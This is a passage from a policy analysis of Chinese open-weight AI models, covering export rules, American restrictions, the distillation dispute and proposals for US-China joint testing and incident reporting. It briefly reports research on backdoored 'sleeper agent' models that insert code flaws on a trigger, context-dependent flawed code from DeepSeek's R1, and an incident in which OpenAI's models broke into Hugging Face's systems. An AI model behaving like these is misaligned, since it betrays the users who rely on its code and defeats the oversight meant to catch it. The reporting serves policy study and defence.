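The best evidence for this reading is the summer talks, when officials were considering direct limits on foreign downloads. The draft would also require permission to publish a leading model. Once that requirement is in place, the ministries could close the route by changing which exports qualify for an automatic licence, without designing a new system. Gradient Flow advised users in July not to assume that all future Chinese releases would be open.

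Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster, denied that the catalogue marked a change of policy. It pointed out that the ministry had explained what it would not control in more detail than what it would. The account has an obvious interest in reassuring foreign users, but this observation is correct.

Beijing also has practical reasons to keep models open, as Cheung and Wang explain. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power. Open models let developers elsewhere contribute improvements, which makes up for part of that shortage. They also help Chinese chipmakers, who can use the weights to adapt their chips and software to run the models well. Governments that build on Chinese models may come to accept Chinese technical standards.

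Not all of these reasons require foreign access to the weights. Chipmakers in China could get the weights under a domestic licence, but outside improvements and influence abroad depend on a worldwide release. A ban on exporting the best models would sacrifice those two benefits, so it is unlikely unless officials come to see the risks as much greater or the models as too valuable to share.

Closing therefore has the least support of the three readings so far. The draft does not apply the summer's most restrictive ideas to open models. It looks most like an attempt to gather information now and keep the option of stricter control later. Beijing could use that option for security, for bargaining or to keep its best technology at home, and the text alone does not show which purpose will matter most.

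### Evidence to watch for

The final catalogue will provide the first useful evidence of what the ministries want. If they want a security filter, they will probably ask for test results before granting a licence, or replace the top-ten condition with a list of dangerous abilities. If they want to close the system, the simplest change would be to remove open releases from automatic licensing. If they mainly want to know what Chinese companies export, they can keep the draft as it is.

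Refusals and delays would reveal more about the purpose of the rules than their text does. If Beijing is using the rules for security, it should block models with strong hacking or biological abilities, including some that rank outside the top ten, and approve models weaker in those areas, whatever their size. It should also treat similar models alike even when relations with Washington change. If Beijing is using the rules for bargaining, approvals should slow down after new American chip controls or sanctions and speed up after a deal. This pattern would probably appear in private installations and company sales before open releases, because officials can single out American buyers in those transactions.

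If China were closing its models, the delay between a model's launch as a service and the release of its weights would grow across several companies, regardless of the model's risks. Commercial motives could also explain such delays, since Alibaba was keeping some of its best models closed before the draft existed. The clearest evidence would be a company that had promised to publish a model's weights, as Moonshot did with K3, and then could not get a licence to do so.

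## American measures against Chinese open-weight models

As of early December 2026, no federal rule stops a private American company from downloading and using a Chinese open-weight model. Current rules keep DeepSeek out of government systems and limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy or rent. Officials threatened further restrictions after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July but have not imposed them.

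| Where it acts | Measure | Legal basis | Status | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government use | Bans on DeepSeek | Defence act, federal security powers, governors' orders | In force | Agencies, some contractors |
| Private use | Limits or warnings | Existing powers over foreign technology, or a new law | Proposed | American companies |
| Dealings with developers | Entity List | Export Administration Regulations | In force for Z.ai; threatened over distillation | Anyone exporting to the firm |
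| Dealings with developers | Treasury sanctions | Emergency-powers and trade-secret laws | Threatened | Americans dealing with the firm |
| Chips | Export licences | Export Administration Regulations | In force | Chip sellers and resellers |
| Rented computing | BIS rule of November 2026 | The same regulations, section 744.24 | In force | Suppliers of chips to data centres |

### Government devices and contracts

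Texas barred DeepSeek from state-owned devices in January 2025, less than two weeks after R1 came out, and New York and Virginia followed in February. In December 2025, the annual defence authorisation act required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems and restricted contractors' use of it. In October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) banned DeepSeek from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

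Federal law gives DHS two ways to impose such a ban. The department can issue a binding security directive to civilian agencies, as it did in 2017 against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. It can also order a product excluded under a 2018 supply-chain security law, and that order can bind contractors too. Neither power covers a company that does no government work.

These bans make most sense for DeepSeek's own chatbot, which sends users' prompts to servers in China. A copy of R1 on an agency's own server sends nothing to DeepSeek, so banning it needs another justification, such as hidden flaws in the weights. An order against "DeepSeek technology" also has to define whether it covers modified versions such as R1 1776, which the American company Perplexity published in February 2025 after retraining R1 to remove its political censorship.

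Because the October order names only one developer, it does not cover Kimi K3.1 Pro, a more capable model from another Chinese company. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill introduced in June 2025, was meant to close such gaps with a federal list of AI products from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea that agencies could not normally buy.

### Proposals to limit private use

In August 2025 the White House's science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, contrasted the administration with the policymakers who had been debating a ban on open weights a year earlier. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) interpreted his remarks as opposing export controls on such models. By July 2026 officials were looking for ways to discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios, lists regulatory pressure, purchasing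 restrictions and cybersecurity warnings as options.

Senator Josh Hawley's bill of January 2025 would have banned imports of Chinese AI technology, with criminal penalties. A milder bill in Congress would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

The Commerce Department might be able to restrict Chinese open-weight models without a new law. Since 2019 it has had the power to prohibit transactions in information technology from foreign adversaries, and in 2024 it used that power to ban sales of Kaspersky's software to Americans. But that power comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which does not let the president block the import of "informational materials" such as books and films. No court has decided whether that exception covers model weights.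 The department could prohibit Kaspersky's sales and updates, but a free download from Hugging Face may involve no sale and no continuing relationship with the developer.

### The Entity List and sanctions

BIS's Entity List covers foreign organisations that may receive American goods, software and technology only under licence. According to ChinaTechNews, the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to the list in 2025, which would have blocked American access to their technology.

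The Entity List restricts what exporters send to a listed firm, so it doesn't cover Americans who only download the firm's weights. BIS added Z.ai to the list in January 2025, when the company was still called Zhipu. Nvidia later compressed Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and Hugging Face used that version to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models. A listing makes it harder for a developer to buy chips and may deter cautious customers, but it doesn't take the developer's models off the American market.

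On 21 July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction foreign developers if it found that their models were stealing from American companies. The next day he wrote on X that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Uren (2026), who reported the post in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought it almost certain that the administration would put some Chinese companies on the Entity List. By mid-October it had listed none over distillation, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

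Bessent could rely on the emergency-powers act or on a law of January 2023 that requires sanctions for significant theft of American trade secrets. Full blocking sanctions would stop Americans from paying Moonshot for API access and stop large American hosts from signing the separate agreement that Kimi K3's licence requires of them. Sanctions would be much harder to apply to a small firm that already had the weights and owed Moonshot nothing, and the firm could argue that the weights were exempt as informational material.

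### Chips and rented computers

The US Bureau of Industry and Security has required licences for exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In January 2026 it agreed to consider some applications case by case, according to the Compute Law Blog. The change covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP measures a chip's speed, adjusted for the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, qualifies, but the company's newer Blackwell chips are too powerful to qualify.

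Chinese developers could avoid these limits by renting American chips in other countries. The new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, is meant to stop this. BIS (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or owned by a parent there. Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million and linked data centres count as one.

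An H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, also has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is equal to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

DeepSeek trained V3, the model underneath R1, on 2,048 chips of similar speed, or about 2.7 times the threshold. But the training took only 2.8 million chip-hours, so a developer with 760 such chips could complete it in about five months without exceeding the threshold. The rule is therefore a serious obstacle to training the largest models abroad, but a much smaller one to training an efficient model like V3.

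The legal design is more careful than that of the June order against Anthropic. The licence requirement applies to the export or transfer of a physical chip, so BIS does not have to argue that renting out a computer is itself an export. The treatment of existing data centres is more doubtful. Those that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks several of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements can be contested. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

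Four days after the rule took effect, BIS filed to add seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, including the data-centre firm Megaspeed. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS cited a significant risk that the companies would divert advanced chips, but did not find that any had done so. BIS will normally refuse licences for exports to them. Press reports differ on Apex Enterprise Solutions, one of the seven. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) calls it a subsidiary of Alibaba, while Liang (2026), in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, counts it among six firms related to Megaspeed.

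How much these controls slow China down depends on enforcement and on China's own chip industry. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a study dated 2 December 2026, estimates that strict enforcement would raise the American lead in total computing power in 2027 from six times what Chinese firms have to 12 times. By 2030 the lead would be 17 times if Chinese chipmakers struggled to expand and five times if they did well. If Washington let Chinese firms rent chips through American cloud companies, the lead would fall to between three and five times. Rhodium thinks an inconsistent policy somewhere between these two is most likely.

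Less computing power would probably weaken or delay future Chinese models, but it does not affect weights that are already public. It could encourage Chinese companies to publish more weights and let foreign hosts run them, because the November rule also covers computers used to serve customers.

### Controls before and after publication

Khawam argues that export controls work only at the right chokepoints, starting from the June order against Anthropic, which restricted two models whose weights the company had never published. For Chinese developers, this reasoning supports controls on chips and rented computing, which a developer needs before it has anything to publish and again for each new model. Controls on unpublished weights could also work in principle, because the owner can still keep the weights private. But the weights of an unreleased Chinese model are normally in China, out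 of Washington's reach. The 2025 Diffusion Rule tried to extend American law to weights trained abroad on American-designed chips, but BIS deleted that provision, entry 4E091, in the same November rule that tightened access to chips.

Around the time a developer releases a model, it may still need American cloud services to host the model or American customers to pay for support, and sanctions can interfere with both. An order against the developer after the release affects its next model more than the one people have already copied.

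### The distillation dispute

American companies complain that Chinese developers violate their terms of service by using American models' answers as training data, often collected through fake accounts. This technique, called distillation, is ordinary when a company applies it to its own models.

The most detailed public evidence came from Anthropic, which in February 2026 accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, patterns in the requests, information from other firms and, in Moonshot's case, account details that matched the public profiles of senior staff. In the same month, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China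 that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used disguised routes to get around its restrictions. Neither company published the underlying logs, so outsiders have to rely on the companies' descriptions of them.

The White House took up the complaint in July, when Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation of American models. CFi.CN's *Moonshot遭美指控窃取AI模型 财政部威胁制裁* (2026) reports that he named Anthropic's Fable as a target and also accused Moonshot of obtaining banned Nvidia GB300 servers. Moonshot had not replied by 23 July. In Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026), Zhou Mi, a Chinese government researcher, dismissed the American accusations as political anxiety but did not address the technical evidence.

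During peer review of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek told reviewers that it had not trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train the base model contained some text written by OpenAI's models, which could have passed on some of their abilities indirectly.

Published weights are weak evidence of what a model was trained on. Training turns trillions of words into numbers, and nobody can recover the list of training documents from those numbers. A model that calls itself ChatGPT may have been trained on stolen answers, or on web pages where people had posted ChatGPT's answers. Two models may also reason alike because they learned from the same textbooks and programs. A provider could plant rare phrases or statistical patterns in its answers and look for them in a rival's model, but it would have to plant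 them before the rival collected the answers, which the rival could then filter or rewrite.

The provider's own records are better evidence. They show that somebody collected answers, and perhaps who, but not what the collector did with them. To show that distillation explains a model's performance, an investigator would need the developer's training data or testimony from its staff.

The published numbers are not enough to determine how much distillation helped. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be a negligible part of the trillions of words used to train a base model, but later training uses far less data. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples and showed that training small Qwen and Llama models on the same examples could make them good at reasoning. At that scale, 150,000 well-chosen answers from a stronger model could matter, and Moonshot's 3.4 million could matter a great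 deal.

Distillation is still unlikely to be the main explanation for Kimi K3. Fable 5 had been on public sale for only about 19 days when K3 opened to users, because the Commerce Department's order kept Fable 5 offline for most of June. That might be enough time to improve the last stage of training, but not to build a model of 2.8 trillion parameters. Uren quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who didn't think K3's performance "can be explained away by distillation". Ball's view is more credible because his employer has an interest in the opposite conclusion. K3.1 Pro also matched Mythos 5 at hacking in the British tests, although Anthropic had given only selected partners access to Mythos 5.

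Distillation may not be theft of a trade secret, even if it is proven. American law lets a competitor study a product it obtained honestly, and a provider sells its model's answers to anyone who pays. The fake accounts are therefore central to the legal case, because obtaining information by misrepresentation can be unlawful even when buying it openly would be legal.

Providers can act without waiting for a court. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced a function that stops users from altering a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning, and it separated its older and newer models more strictly, as Zhou describes. Such measures take effect before the answers leave Anthropic's computers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting jointly with the Select Committee on China, recommended penalties for illicit extraction, but it also found that American firms help supply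 data used to train Chinese models. Sanctions on Chinese developers would not by themselves stop that trade.

### A ban tested on one model

A ban on Chinese open-weight models might or might not cover models derived from them, depending on how Congress or the Commerce Department words it. In June 2026, according to Lawfare, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. An American cloud company could download that model, compress it, fine-tune it and sell it under its own name from a data centre in the United States.

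A ban on sending data to Chinese companies would not apply, since customers' data stay in Ohio. A ban on dealing with Alibaba would not apply either, because the cloud company got the file from a Brazilian city. A ban that listed Qwen's files by their digital fingerprints would also miss this model, since compressing a file changes its fingerprint.

A ban on Chinese models would cover a model fine-tuned from one only if the ban included derivatives. Officials could often enforce such a ban against a lightly modified copy, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little and an expert with both files can see that one came from the other. Distillation, in which one model is trained on another's answers, is much harder to prove because the two models may have no weights in common. A heavily retrained model would also be harder to trace, and the law would need a cut-off. Lawmakers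 would have to decide whether a model counted as Chinese if a tenth of its weights came from Qwen, or if an American company had trained it from scratch on Qwen's answers.

The number of derivative models would be a further difficulty. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports more than 200,000 derivatives of Qwen alone. Many of their makers are individuals or foreign organisations that have never had to document where their weights came from.

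The cloud company in Ohio would probably comply anyway, because it has assets, lawyers and customers who ask questions. But a criminal could download Rio's model from a server outside the United States and run it on rented hardware. Tony Peng, a writer on Chinese AI quoted in Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, concludes that a ban "would only stop legitimate American companies and researchers". The article compares this to the argument that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding. That reply is inadequate, because a gun law can reduce the supply of guns, while anyone with a copy of a model can make more at almost no cost.

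Peng's objection is strong against a ban meant to stop attackers but weak against one meant to protect American companies from hidden flaws in the models they use, because those companies are the ones the ban has to reach. For that purpose, a government could limit the ban to power grids, hospitals and other critical services. It would then have far fewer users to inspect and could require them to document where their models came from.

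MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, proposes treating Chinese models like any others and requiring safety testing for all models. Regulators would not have to decide which derivatives are Chinese, since testers would examine the model itself. They would still need to restrict the distribution of any model that failed, and this would be as hard to enforce as a ban.

### Building American competitors

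An American company is more likely to give up Qwen if it has an equally good replacement. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China found no American open-weight model that competes on both price and performance, and the first heading in their recommendations is "Build the American Alternative."

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The larger model has 117 billion parameters, about 5 billion of them active for each token, and can run on a single data-centre chip. Both models carry the Apache licence, which permits commercial use. Before the release, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking, and concluded that the result did not reach its own threshold for high risk. No American or Chinese rule requires this kind of test with safeguards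 removed.

Nvidia publishes the weights of its Nemotron models along with much of their training data and code, so outsiders can check more of how they were made. It also has a strong reason to give them away, because people who run open models need chips, which Nvidia sells. However, Nvidia built its OpenReasoning-Nemotron models of July 2025 on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and trained them on answers from DeepSeek-R1. These models therefore still depend on Chinese work, although the objection to foreign distillation does not apply because the Chinese developers' licences allow this use.

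Amazon's Ergo is the closest American competitor in capability. On 3 December 2026, it trailed the best closed models by about twelve weeks more than Kimi K3.1 Pro did. A company that had to switch from Kimi to Ergo would lose some performance, though it might not notice the difference on many tasks.

Public money has played a small part in the supply of American open models. The National Science Foundation pledged $75 million to Ai2 as its share of a joint commitment with Nvidia. That amount is useful for research but modest compared with what a leading company spends on computing. The supply still depends mainly on companies such as Nvidia and Amazon, which can recover their costs by selling other products and services.

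Just Security argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will build on open models because they cannot train their own, and that they would turn to Chinese models if Washington restricted American releases. This is a good argument against unilateral limits on American developers, but it applies less to restrictions on Chinese models inside the United States, which could give American developers more customers at home.

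### Hidden behaviour, dependence and lost revenue

The best security argument for restriction is that a model can pass ordinary tests and still misbehave in particular circumstances. The House committees warn of this, and research shows it is possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

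In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with serious flaws in 19% of its baseline tests. When the request mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27%. CrowdStrike suggested that the increase might be a side effect of training the model to avoid political subjects, and did not conclude that DeepSeek had caused it deliberately. Such flaws expose a company that uses the code whether or not they are deliberate, but accidental ones can also occur in American models, so the finding supports testing more than it supports a ban by nationality.

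The committees compare dependence on Chinese models to the spread of Huawei and ZTE telecommunications equipment. American carriers, mostly small and rural, bought the equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a roughly $5 billion programme to remove it. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes giving away weights and selling the services around them as the same strategy.

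The comparison exaggerates how hard it would be to stop using Chinese models. Replacing a mobile network requires physical work on towers, whereas a company can often swap one language model for another by changing its software. It would have to repeat its tests and fine-tuning, which could take months for a complicated product. In the meantime it would still have the old weights, though not the developer's later improvements. The committees found that Chinese models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track, so nobody can say how expensive it would be to stop suddenly. Their recommendation to find out which models are in use would be worth following whatever Congress decides about a ban.

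Lost revenue is a concern for the companies that fund the most expensive research. Ball has called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that he misunderstands how markets create value. Some loss is plausible, since a developer cannot charge much for an ability that a rival gives away, but customers gain from the lower prices. At the prices in the British institute's comparison, a firm that ran 100,000 cybersecurity tasks on GLM-5.2 instead of Claude Opus 4.6 would save roughly $900,000. Lost revenue alone is therefore a poor reason for a ban, unless officials can show that the lost investment would have been worth more to the public than the lower prices.

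A ban on Chinese open-weight models would deprive users of tools like the one Hugging Face used to investigate the July break-in. Uren reports that GLM-5.2 let the company analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. An American open model that did not refuse such work might have done the job, but the company needed one at once and chose the Chinese model.

A total ban on downloads would also cut off researchers, including those who look for the hidden behaviour that worries Congress. Their work would become harder in the United States, even though the models would remain in use elsewhere. Any restriction should at least exempt research and security testing.

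## The US-China dialogue and proposals for joint rules

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither government's text mentions open-weight models. Scholars in both countries have proposed shared tests, common limits and early warnings. A limit on open releases would have to bind both countries to achieve much, because anyone can download open models released in either country.

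### What the two governments agreed

Xi Jinping paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh. The two sides set up a China-US AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and scheduled the next exchange for November. They also agreed on a channel for AI incidents.

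The White House's version, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), is almost identical on these points. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The White House wrote "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, and promised the next exchange "by" November rather than "in" November.

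Neither text names the participants, defines an incident or requires anyone to act after a warning. Foreign Minister Wang Yi later added that the leaders had agreed to jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). That could include the misuse of open weights, but it applies equally to closed models. Open models had come up more directly in the spring, when American media reported before the leaders' May summit that one of three AI topics would be the misuse of open-source tools by criminals and other non-state groups.

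Economic officials did most of the preparation. CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York just before the visit. They discussed sharing information about AI risks and warning each other early about threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. According to an earlier analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, trade negotiators were now coordinating AI issues, and the talks were likely to lean towards export controls and the governance of models. Using trade teams gives the dialogue a reliable channel because they meet often, but it also makes it easier for either side to hold up safety talks over tariffs or chips.

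Bessent gave the fullest public description of the dialogue on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that a week later, officials had still not explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

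Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to stay under human control. Neither Bessent's remarks nor the Chinese account mentions open weights or a separate session of the new dialogue, so the leaders' conversation may have been the promised November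 exchange. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Xi has usually asked for more than Trump wants to agree to. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). But Xi's public requests have also been general, and he has not publicly offered to limit any Chinese release.

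### Earlier contacts

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed near San Francisco in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, the two leaders agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Official AI talks then lapsed. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a new intergovernmental dialogue. By July the two governments were planning a first session for September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). A commentary from Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising, while Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) suspected that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was pulling ahead.

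### Can either side check the other?

Rival governments often cannot make a deal because neither can check whether the other is keeping it. In June 2026 Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper argued in The Wire China that open-weight models largely avoid this problem. Because anyone can download these models and test them on their own machines, each government could check the other country's models against an agreed standard without visiting the developers or trusting their accounts.

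Loke and Casper add that the two governments have similar interests. Both promote open models, and both would suffer if one caused a disaster that turned the public against all of them. Both have also started to look for dangers in these models. CAISI tests Chinese models, and in 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China urged open-model developers to assess security flaws more thoroughly. A think tank affiliated with the Chinese government tested 15 open programming models for misuse and other risks.

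CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro supports the argument, because CAISI could confirm one of DeepSeek's claims and dispute another without access to the company's offices or records.

Testers can measure what a published model can do, but they cannot tell from its file what data or how much compute was used to train it, and their tests can miss hidden behaviour.

Unreleased models are a bigger problem, because if a government secretly gave the weights of one to its military, the other side would have no file to test. Violations involving published models would be easier to detect but hard to reverse. Suppose both governments promised that their companies would not publish any model able to break into a well-defended network. If a Chinese company broke that promise, American testers could find out within days, but copies would already have spread widely. A country can dismantle forbidden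 missiles, but it could not recall every copy of a model.

Inspection would also be one-sided at present. Americans can examine China's best models, but Chinese officials can examine only weaker American ones, such as Amazon's Ergo. Beijing would probably want something in return for accepting a standard that applied only to open weights. Loke and Casper hope that cooperation on open models could later lead to limits on closed ones, but that would mean giving up the advantage of weights that outsiders can inspect.

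### Shared evaluation methods

Loke and Casper propose a working group of technical and policy experts from both countries, advised by leading AI developers. It would meet regularly to exchange concerns and good practices, and could later write shared standards for high-risk open-weight models. The exchange Bessent described is close to the first step, although he did not limit it to open-weight models. Unofficial meetings have already done some of the preparatory work. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and security since 2019, and its participants compiled a shared glossary of AI terms.

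Each side would disclose how it tests models: the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools a model may use and the methods for removing safeguards. These details can change results considerably. The working group could ask testers in both countries to run the same procedure on a few public models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo. Because both would have identical files, a large disagreement between their results would suggest a mistake or a difference in method.

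The two sides would need to keep some test questions private, but they could exchange examples and scoring rules, and each could write its own private questions following the same pattern.

Either side could check the other's results for a published model by repeating the test, but it would have to trust results for an unreleased model unless the developer gave both governments access.

The main objection is that good tests of dangerous abilities are themselves dangerous. A tester who finds a way to make K3.1 Pro breach a company's defences has built an attack tool that intelligence services in both countries would want. This is a strong reason not to share the most effective techniques, especially in biology, but a weaker objection to agreeing on definitions, scoring and simpler tests. Loke and Casper also warn that either government might use safety standards against the other's companies.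 Joint testing of both countries' models would make that harder.

### Common thresholds for testing

A common threshold would require developers in both countries to test any sufficiently large or capable model for dangerous abilities before publishing its weights. Loke and Casper mention shared "red lines" as a later goal. Scientists from China and the West have already drafted some at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings that began in 2023. Participants have included the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University.

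In Beijing in March 2024, the group proposed barring AI systems from substantially helping anyone design weapons of mass destruction and from carrying out cyberattacks by themselves that cause serious financial losses. In Venice that September, it asked that developers of models above agreed capability thresholds make a convincing case that the models are safe before deploying them. Huang Li, the Chinese legal scholar who wants to list models that nobody may publish, named much the same dangers as the Beijing proposal.

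American state laws and China's draft export rules already share a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but that threshold probably wouldn't cover Kimi K3. A threshold based on ability would work better, provided it was set above the ability of models people can already download. In the British tests, K3.1 Pro attacked simulated networks about as well as Claude Mythos 5, so a threshold at that level would restrict new models without depriving attackers of any ability they already have. Breaking into the hardest of those networks would be a more useful threshold, because GPT-6 Astra has done it and K3.1 Pro has not.

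Both governments would have to reveal something about how capable their companies' unreleased models are, information they treat as sensitive. They could limit the disclosure to whether a model passed or failed.

A digital fingerprint, or hash, could help them check compliance. It is a short string of characters computed from a file, and changing even one number in the file produces a different string. The procedure could work like this:

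1. The developer gives the weights to a testing body in its own country.
2. The testing body computes the fingerprint, runs the tests and sends the fingerprint and results to the other government.
3. When the developer publishes the weights, the other government computes the fingerprint of the public file.
4. If the two fingerprints match, the published file is the one that the testing body received. The other government can then repeat the tests.

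This would expose a company that had one model tested and published another. It would also expose a false report, but only after the release, so it would work mainly as a deterrent. It would not catch a developer that never submitted its model unless the other government tested the published file and found it above the threshold.

Chinese officials could object that such a threshold would protect America's lead. A limit on open releases would mostly affect Chinese companies, while American companies could keep selling more capable closed models. The fairest response would be to require tests for closed models as well. But the American review of new models is voluntary, and Trump said in Shenzhen that he would not allow strong regulation to control or suppress the technology. As long as he holds that position, the United States can offer China very little in return for accepting a threshold.

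### Advance notice of major releases

This proposal would require each government to tell the other before one of its companies published a highly capable model. The September agreement has no such requirement. The closest published proposal came from the first meeting of the International Dialogues, held in England in October 2023. Its participants wanted governments to register models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies and derivatives. A bilateral agreement could also require the two governments to share some of that information with each other.

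A military precedent is the agreement, in force since 1988, that requires Washington and Moscow to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile, so that neither mistakes a test for an attack. Notice of a model release would instead give the other country time to test the model and repair software that the model could be used to attack.

A notice might contain the model's name, size, planned release date and test results on dangerous tasks. China could provide the name, size and date fairly easily, because companies there already have to register listed technology before exporting it. The US government would have more work, because its voluntary review exempts open-weight models and no federal rule requires Nvidia or Amazon to tell officials about a release.

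Compliance would be easier to check than for any of the other proposals. If a leading model appeared on Hugging Face without a notice, anyone could see that it was missing. Testers could also check the results in the notice against the published model.

Companies would object that competitors could use a notice to time their own launches, and that spies could use it to choose which files to steal. This objection is strong for closed models but much weaker for open weights, because the developer is about to release the file anyway and a thief would gain only a few weeks of early access. Sharing the notice with only a few officials would reduce the commercial risk.

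The notice would be useful only if it gave testers more than the eleven days they had with Kimi K3. A month would let them run more tests and give software companies a chance to fix the most serious flaws. Because notice would not let either government stop a release, it is less valuable than a threshold but much easier to accept.

### Joint handling of incidents

In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue for regular contact before an emergency. Both governments have already agreed to this proposal in principle. As Bessent describes it, either side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models.

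That arrangement suits closed models because the developer can examine its own records, as OpenAI could when two of its models broke into Hugging Face in July. But suppose a criminal group runs Moonshot's open-weight K3.1 Pro on rented machines in a third country and uses it to attack an American hospital. Moonshot would have no record of the attack, so Beijing could not report it. The hospital and American investigators would learn of it first. For open weights, the country under attack therefore needs to warn the country where the developer is based, and perhaps others that use the same software.

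Such a warning could still be useful after publication. Moonshot could not recall the model, but it could train its next model differently and alert the cloud companies that host the current one. Chinese hospitals could repair the same flaw before somebody attacked them too.

Sending a report through the channel would reveal a weakness in the sender's own systems and perhaps how its investigators work. The sender might also identify the wrong model, because code written by one model can look much like code written by another. Bessent said on television in November that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, and gave this as a reason for American laboratories to keep their lead. A report through the channel would need to give the Chinese side enough technical detail to act on.

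Neither government could check whether the other was reporting everything. Companies or journalists would later disclose some unreported incidents, but a government could keep many others secret. The two sides could at least test the connection regularly and agree on examples of what to report.

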